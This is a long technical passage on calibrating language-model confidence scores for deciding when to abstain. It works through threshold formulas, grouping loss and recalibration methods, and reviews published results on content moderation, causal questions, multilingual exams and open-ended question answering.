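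If a regression includes both a log-probability confidence and a stated confidence, the share of variance attributed to each depends partly on how linear its relationship with the outcome is. Calibrating only one of them can therefore change the shares without adding any information.

Linear residuals can mislead even when one score is an exact function of the other. In the thirty-answer example, regressing calibrated confidence on raw confidence leaves residuals of 0.012, −0.134 and 0.122 at the three levels. These residuals correlate with correctness, and adding the calibrated score to a regression that already contains the raw score raises $R^2$ by 0.044. The calibrated score can be computed from the raw score, so it holds no extra information about correctness, but a researcher could conclude from the higher $R^2$ that it does. Controlling for the raw score as a set of categories, or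 with a flexible curve, would remove the false effect.

Ties created by a calibrator affect gamma and AUROC differently, because gamma leaves tied pairs out and AUROC counts each as half. Galil and colleagues give the relationship between the two as $\gamma = 2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1$, but this holds only without ties. In the thirty-answer example, gamma is 0.714, while the formula would give 0.533. Ties can also move the two measures in opposite directions. When isotonic regression tied the two middle levels of the forty new answers, AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.727, but gamma rose from 0.629 to 0.672, because the score had ordered the newly tied pairs less reliably than the rest.

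## When a calibrated probability changes the decision to abstain

A strictly increasing calibrator keeps answers in the same order, but it can change which ones pass a fixed threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The probability at which answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

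$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,c = p(1+c) - c.$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when $p(1+c) \ge c$, or

$$p \ge \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Answering and abstaining have the same expected score when the probability of being correct equals the threshold. With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. Penalties of 1, 3, 9 and 99 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99. A threshold of $t$ corresponds to a penalty of $t/(1-t)$.

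High penalties increase the harm from small errors in confidence. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.99 to answers that are right 95% of the time. With a penalty of 99, the rule accepts these answers, and each one loses 4 points on average.

Abstaining can also carry a penalty, for example when a person has to deal with the question instead. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) use a general formula for the threshold that they credit to Charles Elkan (2001). For abstention, the threshold is the loss that abstaining avoids when the answer is wrong, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from answering when the answer is right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining loses 0.2, the avoided loss is 2.8 and the gain is 1.2. The threshold is then 0.7, down from 0.75 when abstaining has no penalty.

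### The ten answers with a penalty of 3

In the ten-answer example, four of the five answers with a raw confidence of 0.99 were right, as were two of the five with 0.90. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the system should answer when its confidence is at least 0.75. All ten raw scores meet this threshold, so the system gives six right answers and four wrong ones and scores $6 - 12 = -6$ points. After temperature scaling with $T = 4$, only the five answers that started at 0.99 meet it, now at 0.759, and the system scores $4 - 3 = +1$.

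| Treatment | Five answers, four right | Five answers, two right | ECE | Answers given | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.345 | 10 | −6 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 4 | 0.759 | 0.634 | 0.137 | 5 | +1 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 5.3 | 0.704 | 0.602 | 0.149 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 12 | 0.595 | 0.546 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Platt scaling | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0 | 5 | +1 |

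Any temperature above 2 and up to about 4.18 would score the same as $T = 4$. The temperature that maximises likelihood, about 5.3, is above this range. It lowers the first group's confidence to 0.704, which is below 0.75, so the system withholds answers it should have given, since 80% of them are right. At $T = 12$ the ECE is much lower than at $T = 4$, but the system again answers nothing. ECE measures calibration across the whole scale, but the decision to answer depends only on which side of 0.75 each score falls.

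### Moving the threshold instead

The system can also earn the extra points without calibration. If it keeps the raw scores and sets its threshold above 0.90 and up to 0.99, it gives the first five answers and earns 1 point. The raw threshold equivalent to 0.75 after rescaling with $T = 4$ is 0.988, because its logit is 4.39, and a quarter of that is 1.10, the logit of 0.75.

As shown earlier, for any threshold on scores from a strictly increasing calibrator, there is a threshold on the raw scores that accepts the same answers. For a single known penalty, calibrating the scores and tuning the raw threshold are therefore interchangeable. Both require labelled answers. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that the two take the same effort when the new threshold comes from the calibration curve, which gives the accuracy at each raw score. A developer can also skip the curve, try many thresholds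 on labelled answers and keep the one that earns the most points.

The equivalence fails when the calibrator changes the order of the answers, as temperature scaling can with three or more options. It also fails when accuracy falls as the score rises. In the earlier example of forty answers, the groups with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 had accuracies of 80%, 50%, 70% and 20%. With a penalty of 1.5 points for a wrong answer, answering gains points on average only when the probability of being correct is above 0.6. No single threshold on the raw score earns more than 5 points. Histogram binning earns 7.5 because it lets the system skip the 0.8 group and still answer the 0.7 group. But if the middle groups' accuracies were reversed only by chance, and the true values are 70% for the 0.8 group and 50% for the 0.7 group, then on forty new answers the binned scores would earn 2.5 points on average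 and a raw threshold of 0.8 would earn 7.5.

### When calibration is more useful than a tuned threshold

Calibration is useful when the penalty can change after fitting. The Platt-scaled scores of 0.8 and 0.4 can be used with any penalty. If the penalty drops to 0.5, the formula gives a threshold of one third, and the system answers all ten questions for 4 points. If it rises to 9, the threshold is 0.9 and the system abstains throughout, for 0 points. A raw threshold tuned for a penalty of 3 would still accept the first five answers in both cases, scoring 3.5 points in the first and −5 in the second. Retuning it would require the labelled answers again.

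This flexibility requires the scores to be accurate near every threshold that might be used. The scores from $T = 4$ led to the best decision for a penalty of 3, but they don't for a penalty of 1. Both 0.759 and 0.634 are above the new threshold of 0.5, so the system answers everything and earns 2 points, but answering only the first five would earn 3. No temperature can fix this on two-option questions, because the confidence never falls below 0.5 and the system therefore never abstains when the penalty is 1 or less.

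Several models can also share one threshold if their scores are calibrated. In Hu's content-moderation tests, the best temperature was 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. These temperatures change a raw confidence of 0.99 to about 0.85 for OLMo but only 0.62 for Llama. A calibrated threshold of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a raw threshold of 0.951 for OLMo and 0.99995 for Llama. Similarly, a model that is more overconfident on some tasks than on others may need a separate calibrator for each task.

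Calibration matters most when the system passes its probabilities on to people. The developer can't choose a threshold for them, because a wrong answer may lose one reader a point in a quiz and lead another to harm a patient. Readers can apply their own thresholds to a calibrated probability, but a raw probability of 0.99 would mislead them if such answers are correct only 80% of the time.

A calibrated threshold also limits the error rate among accepted answers. Luo and colleagues note that, with perfect calibration, accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 keeps this rate within 20%. By definition, the accepted answers' accuracy then equals their average confidence, which is at least 0.8. Raw scores give no such limit. In the ten-answer example, a raw threshold of 0.95 had a selective risk of 20%, above the 5% limit that perfect calibration would give.

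### Different cases with the same score

Calibration only makes a confidence score match the average accuracy of the answers that share it. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8. Half of them each have a 95% chance of being right, and the other half each have a 65% chance. The average is 80%, so the score is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a system has a calibrated confidence of 80% on each of 100 questions, but its accuracy is 95% on half of them and 65% on the other half. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the system should answer when its confidence is above 75%. It therefore answers all 100 questions, getting 80 right and 20 wrong on average, for 20 points. If it could tell the two halves apart, it would answer only the questions with 95% accuracy and earn 40 points on average. A calibrator that uses only the confidence score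 cannot separate them, because every question has the same score.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure this mixing by the grouping loss, the variance of the true probabilities among answers with the same score. Here it is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The harm from mixing depends on the threshold. With a penalty of 1, both halves are above the threshold of 0.5, so answering everything is best and the mixing does no harm. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is 0.8, and answering everything earns nothing, while answering only the better half would earn 37.5 points.

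### What recalibration can recover

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that accepting answers whose perfectly calibrated scores reach the threshold from the formula is at least as good as any other rule based only on the score. Such a rule has to accept or reject answers with the same score together, and accepting them is at least as good as abstaining exactly when their average accuracy reaches the threshold. The points a system loses, compared with one that knows every answer's true probability of being correct, are therefore the sum of a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping loss. Neither part can be negative, and recalibration can remove only the part due to miscalibration.

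The part due to miscalibration has an exact formula. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the answers at some raw score and $t$ the threshold. If the raw and calibrated scores lead to the same decision, miscalibration costs nothing. If they lead to different decisions, it costs

$$(1+c)\,|a - t|$$

points per answer. In the ten-answer example, the two scores disagree only about the five answers at 0.90, which are right 40% of the time. The cost is $4 \times 0.35 = 1.4$ points each, or 7 in total, which is the whole difference between −6 and +1.

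There is no exact formula for the other part that uses only the grouping loss $V$, because two mixtures with the same variance can lie differently around the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove lower and upper limits instead. When $a \ge t$, the loss per answer is at least

$$(1+c)\,\max\big(0,\; V - (1-a)(a-t)\big),$$

and for any $a$ it is at most

$$\frac{1+c}{2}\Big(\sqrt{V + (a-t)^2} - |a-t|\Big).$$

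For the mixed group of 100 answers with a penalty of 3, these limits are 5 and 21.6 points, and the actual loss is 20. The lower limit shows when mixing must cause a loss. Any variation causes a loss if $a$ is exactly at the threshold, but if $a$ is far from it, moderate variation may leave every case on the same side and cause no loss.

The proofs use the true calibration curve, but a real calibrator estimates it from a sample and can add errors. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how well their estimates predict actual gains from recalibration, using six pretrained models on 14 hate speech detection datasets, with 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration explained 88% of the variance in the gain from isotonic regression. ECE and three related measures correlated very little with the gain from any of the five recalibration methods tested. The experiments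 covered flagging text rather than abstaining from answering, but the same theory applies to both because each is a choice between two options.

More elaborate recalibration didn't help. Isotonic regression gave larger gains than the other four methods and ran at least ten times as fast. Methods that also use the input, such as retraining the last layer of the network, gave larger improvements. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation. It divides the inputs into regions and replaces each score with the accuracy of cases that share both the score and the region. This is like calibrating geography and law answers separately, as in the earlier example, except that an algorithm finds the groups. The gains were smaller than those from retraining, and regions that are too small contain too few labelled cases to estimate accuracy reliably.

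### Stating the penalty in the question

In all these examples, a rule outside the model applies the threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer and letting it decide whether to answer. They want to change benchmarks, most of which set the penalty to zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Guessing is always the best strategy on such a test, so teaching a model to abstain lowers its score.

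"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests adding an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With this penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above $t$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Several exams for people also state a penalty in their instructions, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

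Kalai and colleagues argue that the right penalty for errors depends on the use, so developers would never agree on a hidden one. If the question states the penalty, grading can be fair even if the number is arbitrary, and a single model might be the best at every threshold. The goal is what they call behavioral calibration, where the model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Testers can check this by counting right answers, errors and abstentions at several thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. They acknowledge that treating all mistakes as equally bad is a simplification.

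Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stated scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. Models earned a reward of $t$ for abstaining instead of a penalty for wrong answers, which leads to the same best decision. The paper also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without stated scoring, this method reduced both errors and accuracy, so an accuracy benchmark would discourage its use. With stated scoring, it beat the ordinary answers for every model at every penalty, although at a penalty of zero the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

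The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered in the ordinary way, so they would have done better abstaining on every question.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure. As penalties rose, models still rarely abstained and their scores fell steeply. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Some prompts also require the model to work out the threshold itself, unlike the wording of Kalai and colleagues. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used a prompt that set the penalty at 100 points and told the model to maximise its expected reward, which implies a threshold of 100/101, or about 0.99.

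These results don't refute the case for changing benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues claim that stated penalties would give developers a reason to improve abstention, and low scores do give them one. Evidence about training more directly challenges their hope that one model could be best at every threshold. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), one group trained models with the threshold in the prompt, but the models' decisions remained insensitive to it. Another group found that a single model trained to account for the penalty responded only weakly, while models trained separately for each penalty did better than an outside threshold when penalties were high. Until a model reliably follows stated penalties, an outside rule has an advantage because it applies the threshold exactly and needs only a well-calibrated score.

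## Benchmark measurements before and after calibration

Most early studies of language model calibration measured ECE but not how well the scores ranked the answers. More recent studies measure both, on content moderation, causal questions, multilingual exams and open-ended questions. The reductions in ECE they report are empirical results, but when the ranking stays the same after calibration, that often follows mathematically from the method.

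### How post-training affects calibration

Jiang and colleagues found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were badly calibrated. They tried to improve calibration by fine-tuning the models on sets of candidate answers, applying temperature scaling, and training a separate classifier to predict correctness. They evaluated these methods by accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), so their results don't show whether the scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

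Two later reports linked poor calibration to post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's large pre-trained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt labeled the options with letters. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, the models looked badly calibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same effect on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The report gives no AUROC.

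A likely reason is that pre-training penalises inaccurate probabilities through the log-likelihood, while reinforcement learning rewards only the answer. A model can then gain reward by putting more probability on a preferred answer, even when that makes its confidence less accurate.

Newer measurements suggest that overconfidence is common after post-training but not universal. All six general-purpose models in Hu's content-moderation tests needed a temperature above 1. Nikas and colleagues also found overconfidence to be the main fault in their instruction-tuned models. But Zhou and colleagues measured an average confidence of 58.8% for the instruction-tuned LLaMA3 on English exam questions, slightly below its accuracy of 61.2%. Its confidence was further below its accuracy in most other languages. Aya, a model built for multilingual use, was overconfident in both English and other languages.

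The type of post-training also seems to matter. Hu compared the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. The latter had an ECE of 0.109 and an accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 0.368 and 53.6% for the instruction-tuned model. None of these newer studies tests a pre-trained model alongside its post-trained version, so they can't isolate the effect of post-training as the GPT-4 comparison did.

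### Two-option tasks

Hu's tests of whether models flag unsafe content used about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of the seven benchmarks. Hu repeated the fitting and testing on 20 random splits of the items. The table gives the average results, along with the error rate on all items and on the half with the highest confidence.

| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
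|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Because there are only two options, scaling cannot change the last two columns, and Hu didn't measure them again. The temperatures and the reductions in ECE are empirical results. Llama needed a temperature more than three times OLMo's, which could not have been predicted from the mathematics alone.

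Models also differ in how well their confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo had the same raw ECE, but keeping only the more confident half of the answers reduced Qwen's error rate by about two-thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. A developer comparing the two models only by ECE would have no reason to prefer either.

Llama's ECE after scaling is still 0.118, almost as high as OLMo's before scaling. The cause is probably that Llama flags nearly everything, so its decisions are right on 92% of harmful items but only 15% of harmless ones. A temperature of 9 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.58, which is much too low for the harmful items and much too high for the harmless ones. Temperature scaling reduces confidence in both decisions by the same rule, so it can't correct a bias towards one of them. Adding an intercept to the logit for "flag" could correct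 the bias, but it would also change some of the decisions.

Causal questions gave a similar result. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another. The questions came from six published causal graphs on subjects such as liver disease and river ecology. The correct answer is "yes" only if the graph has an arrow from the first variable to the second. A model's confidence is the larger of its probabilities for "yes" and "no", after rescaling the two to sum to 1.

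This confidence was often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. The five models with 31 to 72 billion parameters averaged 62.0% accuracy and an AUROC of only 0.582. Their calibration error averaged 0.217, but Kumar and colleagues average the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy rather than the gaps themselves. Their figure corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.47, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Hu's figures.

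Kumar and colleagues then rescaled the saved logits of Gemma-4-31B and Qwen2.5-72B at a range of temperatures, but did not use separate data to choose the best one. Gemma's calibration error and Brier score fell as the temperature rose, while Qwen's calibration changed less. AUROC barely changed for either model.

With two options, AUROC should stay exactly unchanged, so the small differences probably come from the calculation. Rounding may be one cause, since it can create ties between confidences very close to 1. The scores also combine several spellings of "yes" and "no", and rescaling each spelling before combining them would give a slightly different result from rescaling the totals. The flat AUROC is therefore mainly a check on the arithmetic, and the more informative result about the models is how low AUROC was before calibration.

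### One calibrator for many languages

Zhou and colleagues used two multilingual tests, MMMLU (a human translation of MMLU) and Belebele (a reading comprehension test). For the usual confidence score, taken from the model's last layer, they fitted one temperature and one isotonic regression for all languages together.

The table compares these with their improved score on MMMLU, in percentages. For each language, the improved score averages the answer's probability over the layers that were better calibrated than the last one. They got each layer's probabilities by applying the model's output step to it.

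| Score and calibrator | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 Brier | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya Brier | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, raw | 22.44 | 23.03 | 64.05 | 24.39 | 30.45 | 68.31 |
| Last layer, one temperature | 23.35 | 22.59 | 64.05 | 15.40 | 23.76 | 68.31 |
| Last layer, one isotonic regression | 20.23 | 22.55 | 63.47 | 9.15 | 22.02 | 68.07 |
| Selected layers, raw | 5.96 | 20.51 | 72.94 | 11.42 | 22.70 | 68.38 |
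| Selected layers, temperature per language | 4.34 | 19.73 | 73.40 | 4.88 | 21.87 | 68.49 |
| Selected layers, isotonic per language | 3.09 | 20.51 | 69.13 | 3.45 | 21.46 | 67.10 |

A single temperature lowered Aya's ECE considerably but raised LLaMA3's. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to differences between languages. LLaMA3's average confidence was 19 percentage points below its accuracy in Japanese, 10 points below in Italian and 2 points above in Yoruba. A temperature low enough to correct the Japanese scores would make the Yoruba scores more overconfident.

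The ECE figures need caution, however, because some of the study's results are impossible under the usual definition. Within any bin, the average squared error is at least as large as the square of the average error. It follows that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{Brier}.$$

Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 49.70% and a Brier score of 11.72% for Mistral on Bengali questions. A Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the ECE when both are computed from the same confidence scores and correctness labels, but here the squared ECE is 0.247, more than twice the Brier score of 0.117. DeepSeek's results on Korean and Yoruba also break this limit.

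These figures would make sense if the calculation gave every bin equal weight, so that a bin with a handful of answers counted as much as one with hundreds. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right. If its answers reached all ten bins, its average confidence across the bins would be about 50%, and so would the gap between confidence and accuracy. The published results can't confirm this explanation, but LLaMA3's average ECE in the table is close to its average in the language-by-language results, so both probably come from the same formula.

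Zhou and colleagues describe each confidence score as the largest of four probabilities that sum to 1, so it can't be below 25%. But LLaMA3's average confidence is 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. The four probabilities probably sum to less than 1 because the model also assigns some probability to tokens other than the answer letters. If so, some of LLaMA3's apparent underconfidence comes from the probability on those tokens rather than doubt about which option is right.

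The Brier score and AUROC don't use bins, so the first problem doesn't affect them and they show more clearly what each method contributes. For Aya, isotonic regression on the last layer lowered the Brier score from 30.45% to 22.02%, and the best result with selected layers was only slightly lower, at 21.46%. Most of Aya's problem was therefore the scale of its confidence, which an ordinary calibrator can fix. For LLaMA3, calibrating the last layer lowered the Brier score by only about half a point, while selecting layers lowered it by 2.5 points and raised AUROC by almost 9. LLaMA3 also gained more from selecting layers on Belebele, where its Brier score fell from 20.38% to 19.07% with isotonic regression and to 14.35% with selected layers.

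The calibration method with the lowest ECE didn't always have the best Brier score or AUROC. Isotonic regression for each language gave LLaMA3 its lowest ECE on MMMLU, 3.09%, but left the Brier score unchanged and lowered AUROC. Temperature scaling for each language gave a higher ECE but the best Brier score and AUROC in that column group.

The comparison favours the selected layers in that their calibrators were fitted separately for each language, while the last layer's calibrators covered all languages. Fitting the last layer's scores separately for each language too would show how much of the advantage comes from the layers and how much from knowing the language. Some of it must come from the layers, because using the same set of layers for every language also raised LLaMA3's AUROC, to 73.91%, before any calibration.

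The pattern continued in the much larger LLaMA-3.1-70B. Isotonic regression lowered its Brier score from 22.10% to 21.34% and left AUROC at about 65%. Selecting layers for each language lowered the Brier score to 15.76% and raised AUROC to 79.42%.

### Changing the score or the model

Kumar and colleagues found another score that ranked answers better than the rescaled probabilities. They asked each question with five different prompts and used the share of prompts that produced the majority answer. For the larger models, the score raised AUROC from 0.582 to 0.772 and lowered squared calibration error from 0.217 to 0.016. It has only three possible values, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, because a majority of five is three, four or five.

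Part of the gain comes from scoring different answers. The agreement score rates the majority answer, which was right 82.0% of the time, while the probability score rates answers from single prompts, which were right 62.0% of the time. The agreement method also requires running the model five times instead of once.

Kumar and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for agreement over the other scores, but with their test the result would not have been significant even if agreement had done better on every dataset. They compared four kinds of confidence over six datasets using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With six pairs of results, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.03125. Correcting for the six comparisons between scores raises this to 0.1875, which is the lowest corrected value they report.

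Nikas and colleagues went further and changed the model. They looked for patterns in a model's internal activations that distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones, then used these patterns to make its confidence more accurate. Their main tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One method, steering, adds an ambiguity pattern to the activations while the model runs. Another, DART, fine-tunes the model while discouraging changes unrelated to ambiguity. For each training question $i$, it minimises

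$$(1-\lambda_i)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE},i} + \lambda_i\,\lVert (I-P)(h_i - h_{0,i}) \rVert^2.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE},i}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $h_i$ and $h_{0,i}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. $P$ projects a vector onto the ambiguity patterns, so the second term penalises only changes outside them. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. When this probability is close to 1, the first term almost disappears and does little to raise it further.

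They compared DART with plain LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters, and with a version of DART that uses random directions in place of the ambiguity patterns. The table shows the results on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions, many with several interpretations. Smooth ECE measures calibration using a smoothed curve instead of bins. AUC-EURO measures how useful the confidence is for decisions, and higher values are better. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer.

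| Method | Smooth ECE | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART, random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART, ambiguity patterns | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. LoRA closed more than 90% of the gap in smooth ECE between the original model and DART, and its AUC-EURO was almost identical to DART's. The ambiguity patterns further reduced calibration error but also lowered F1 somewhat. Some of the original model's overconfidence may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. Fine-tuning can teach a model the expected format, so some of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from matching the references more often.

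Nikas and colleagues used temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression as calibrators. For MMLU and AmbigQA, they fitted the calibrators on a separate validation set. For TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they kept 684 questions with at least four options and divided them into ten parts. They fitted each calibrator on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

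All four calibrators greatly reduced the original model's calibration error. Adding a calibrator to LoRA or DART often gave even better results, though the gains weren't additive. LoRA and DART kept an advantage in AUC-EURO when every model had the same calibrator, and six other models showed the same pattern. Steering kept its advantage only on Llama-3.3-70B. If two models are well calibrated, any remaining difference in usefulness has to come from better answers or from confidence that separates right from wrong answers more sharply. The study doesn't report AUROC after calibration, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

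Training with LoRA and DART used about 5,000 labelled questions for each of MMLU and AmbigQA, and it requires access to the model's weights. The four calibrators need only the model's confidence scores and a set of marked answers.

### Calibrators on new data

In all these tests, the calibrator was fitted on questions of the same kind as the test questions. A deployed model will receive other topics, prompts and languages. Betthauser and colleagues showed the risk in a test on an unfamiliar logging system, where most of the confident misses remained after rescaling.

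Hu's results for separate benchmarks suggest that a change of topic can have a similar effect. OLMo's raw ECE was 0.446 on BeaverTails, which covers many kinds of harm, and 0.039 on Aegis, another safety benchmark. Its accuracy was about 50% on the first and 69% on the second. If its typical confidence was 0.94 on BeaverTails and 0.69 on Aegis, which would roughly fit these figures, the fitted temperature of 2.7 would lower the first to 0.73 and the second to 0.57. That would leave OLMo far too confident on BeaverTails and make it underconfident on Aegis, where its calibration had been good. This is an estimate, because Hu reports ECE after scaling only for all the benchmarks together.

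A change in the share of harmful content would cause a larger problem. Half of Hu's test items are harmful, but the share is much lower on most platforms. Gemma-2-9B flags 92.5% of harmful items and 27.2% of harmless ones, so about 77% of its flags are correct in the test. If only 5% of content were harmful and these two rates stayed the same, only about 15% of its flags would be correct, and a confidence of 77%, which was accurate in the test, would be far too high.

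If the share of harmful content is known, subtracting a constant from the calibrated logit for "flag" corrects this without new labels. If the share falls from 50% to 5%, the constant is $\ln 19$, or about 2.94. The correction works only if the proportions of harmful and harmless items have changed but the items in each group look the same as before. It lowers the confidence in flags and raises the confidence in leaving content alone, so it changes some decisions and can change the ranking of answers.

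Even the order of the answer letters can change a model's errors. Hu swapped which letters meant "flag" and "do not flag" and tested four models on three of the benchmarks. On a benchmark of moral judgments, the share of harmful items that OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while the share of harmless items it flagged rose from 3% to 73%. Its overall accuracy changed little, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from about 86% to about 55%. A calibrator fitted with one order of letters would therefore assign badly wrong confidence to flags made with the other. Rewording the instructions had a smaller effect, reversing the main direction of a model's errors in only one of 12 cases, compared with four when the letters were swapped.

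A new version of a model probably needs its own calibrator. The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning outputs had an accuracy of 81.5% and an ECE of 0.109, consistent with a typical confidence of about 0.92. Reusing the instruction-tuned version's temperature of 9 would lower that confidence to 0.57, replacing moderate overconfidence with much greater underconfidence.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well one correction works across languages. They generated free-form answers to mathematics problems and general knowledge questions, and looked for the single layer that gave the best-calibrated confidence across all languages. On the mathematics problems, using that layer lowered average ECE outside English from 38.4% to 25.1% but raised it in English from 14.8% to 17.6%. On the general knowledge questions, it raised English ECE from 15.5% to 25.0% and lowered the average for other languages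 by less than 2 points. Average ECE over many languages can therefore improve even when calibration gets worse in the language that was well calibrated to begin with.

Their selection of layers for each language was less fragile. When they deliberately gave 20% of questions the wrong language label, ECE rose by only 0.65 points for Aya and 0.33 points for LLaMA3. The choice of layers depended on the number of labelled questions. Layers selected with 500 questions per language overlapped by 88% with those selected with 1,000, but the overlap fell to 51% with 100 questions. Layers selected on MMMLU and Belebele overlapped by 52% for LLaMA3 and 47% for Aya, but those chosen on Belebele remained useful on MMMLU.

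The calibration gains from fine-tuning may carry over to new questions. Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA and DART on MMLU questions, and both methods also improved calibration on TruthfulQA without further training. But the researchers used TruthfulQA questions to choose the training settings. They also refitted the four simple calibrators on TruthfulQA, so the study doesn't show whether a calibrator fitted on MMLU would have carried over equally well.

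### Calibration without labelled answers

If the pre-trained version of a model is well calibrated, it might replace labelled answers in calibrating the post-trained version. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) proposes giving both versions the same unlabelled questions, then choosing a temperature that brings the post-trained version's confidence close to the pre-trained version's.

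When the pre-trained and post-trained models answer a question differently, the pre-trained model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the post-trained model's answer is right, and it tends to understate the post-trained model's accuracy. Matching the two models' confidence on these questions leads to a temperature that is too high and makes the post-trained model underconfident. The proposed method therefore uses only questions on which both models agree. The paper reports improvements in average ECE of up to 15.08% on common benchmarks.

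This removes the need to mark answers for each new topic, but it relies on the pre-trained model being well calibrated on that topic, which a developer can't check without labelled answers.

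## Tests that withhold answers below a confidence threshold

Researchers can test a confidence score by letting the model answer every question and then counting only the answers whose confidence reaches a threshold.

### Confidence and accuracy in 15 chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. They used up to 6,000 questions from each dataset and asked every question in two wordings, for a total of 642,210 prompts. The models are now old, ranging from Falcon and Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The researchers excluded reasoning models such as o1 because OpenAI's interface gave no probabilities for them.

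Plaut and colleagues' main confidence score was the probability of the answer letter, without rescaling over the listed options. For the open-weight models, they also tested the letter's logit. The two scores can rank answers differently, because adding the same number to every logit changes the letter's logit but not its probability.

Most models gave probabilities above 0.95 even when only 60% of their answers were right. More accurate models were no better calibrated, with a correlation of −0.07 between accuracy and calibration error. Llama 3.1 had a much lower calibration error than Llama 3.0 at almost the same accuracy, so calibration can change a lot between releases of similar ability.

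More accurate models were better at assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. Average AUROC rose from 0.525 for Falcon 7B to 0.842 for GPT-4o, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.81 using probability as the confidence score and 0.87 using the logit. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.91 in an earlier version of the study, in which Plaut and colleagues tested 14 models.

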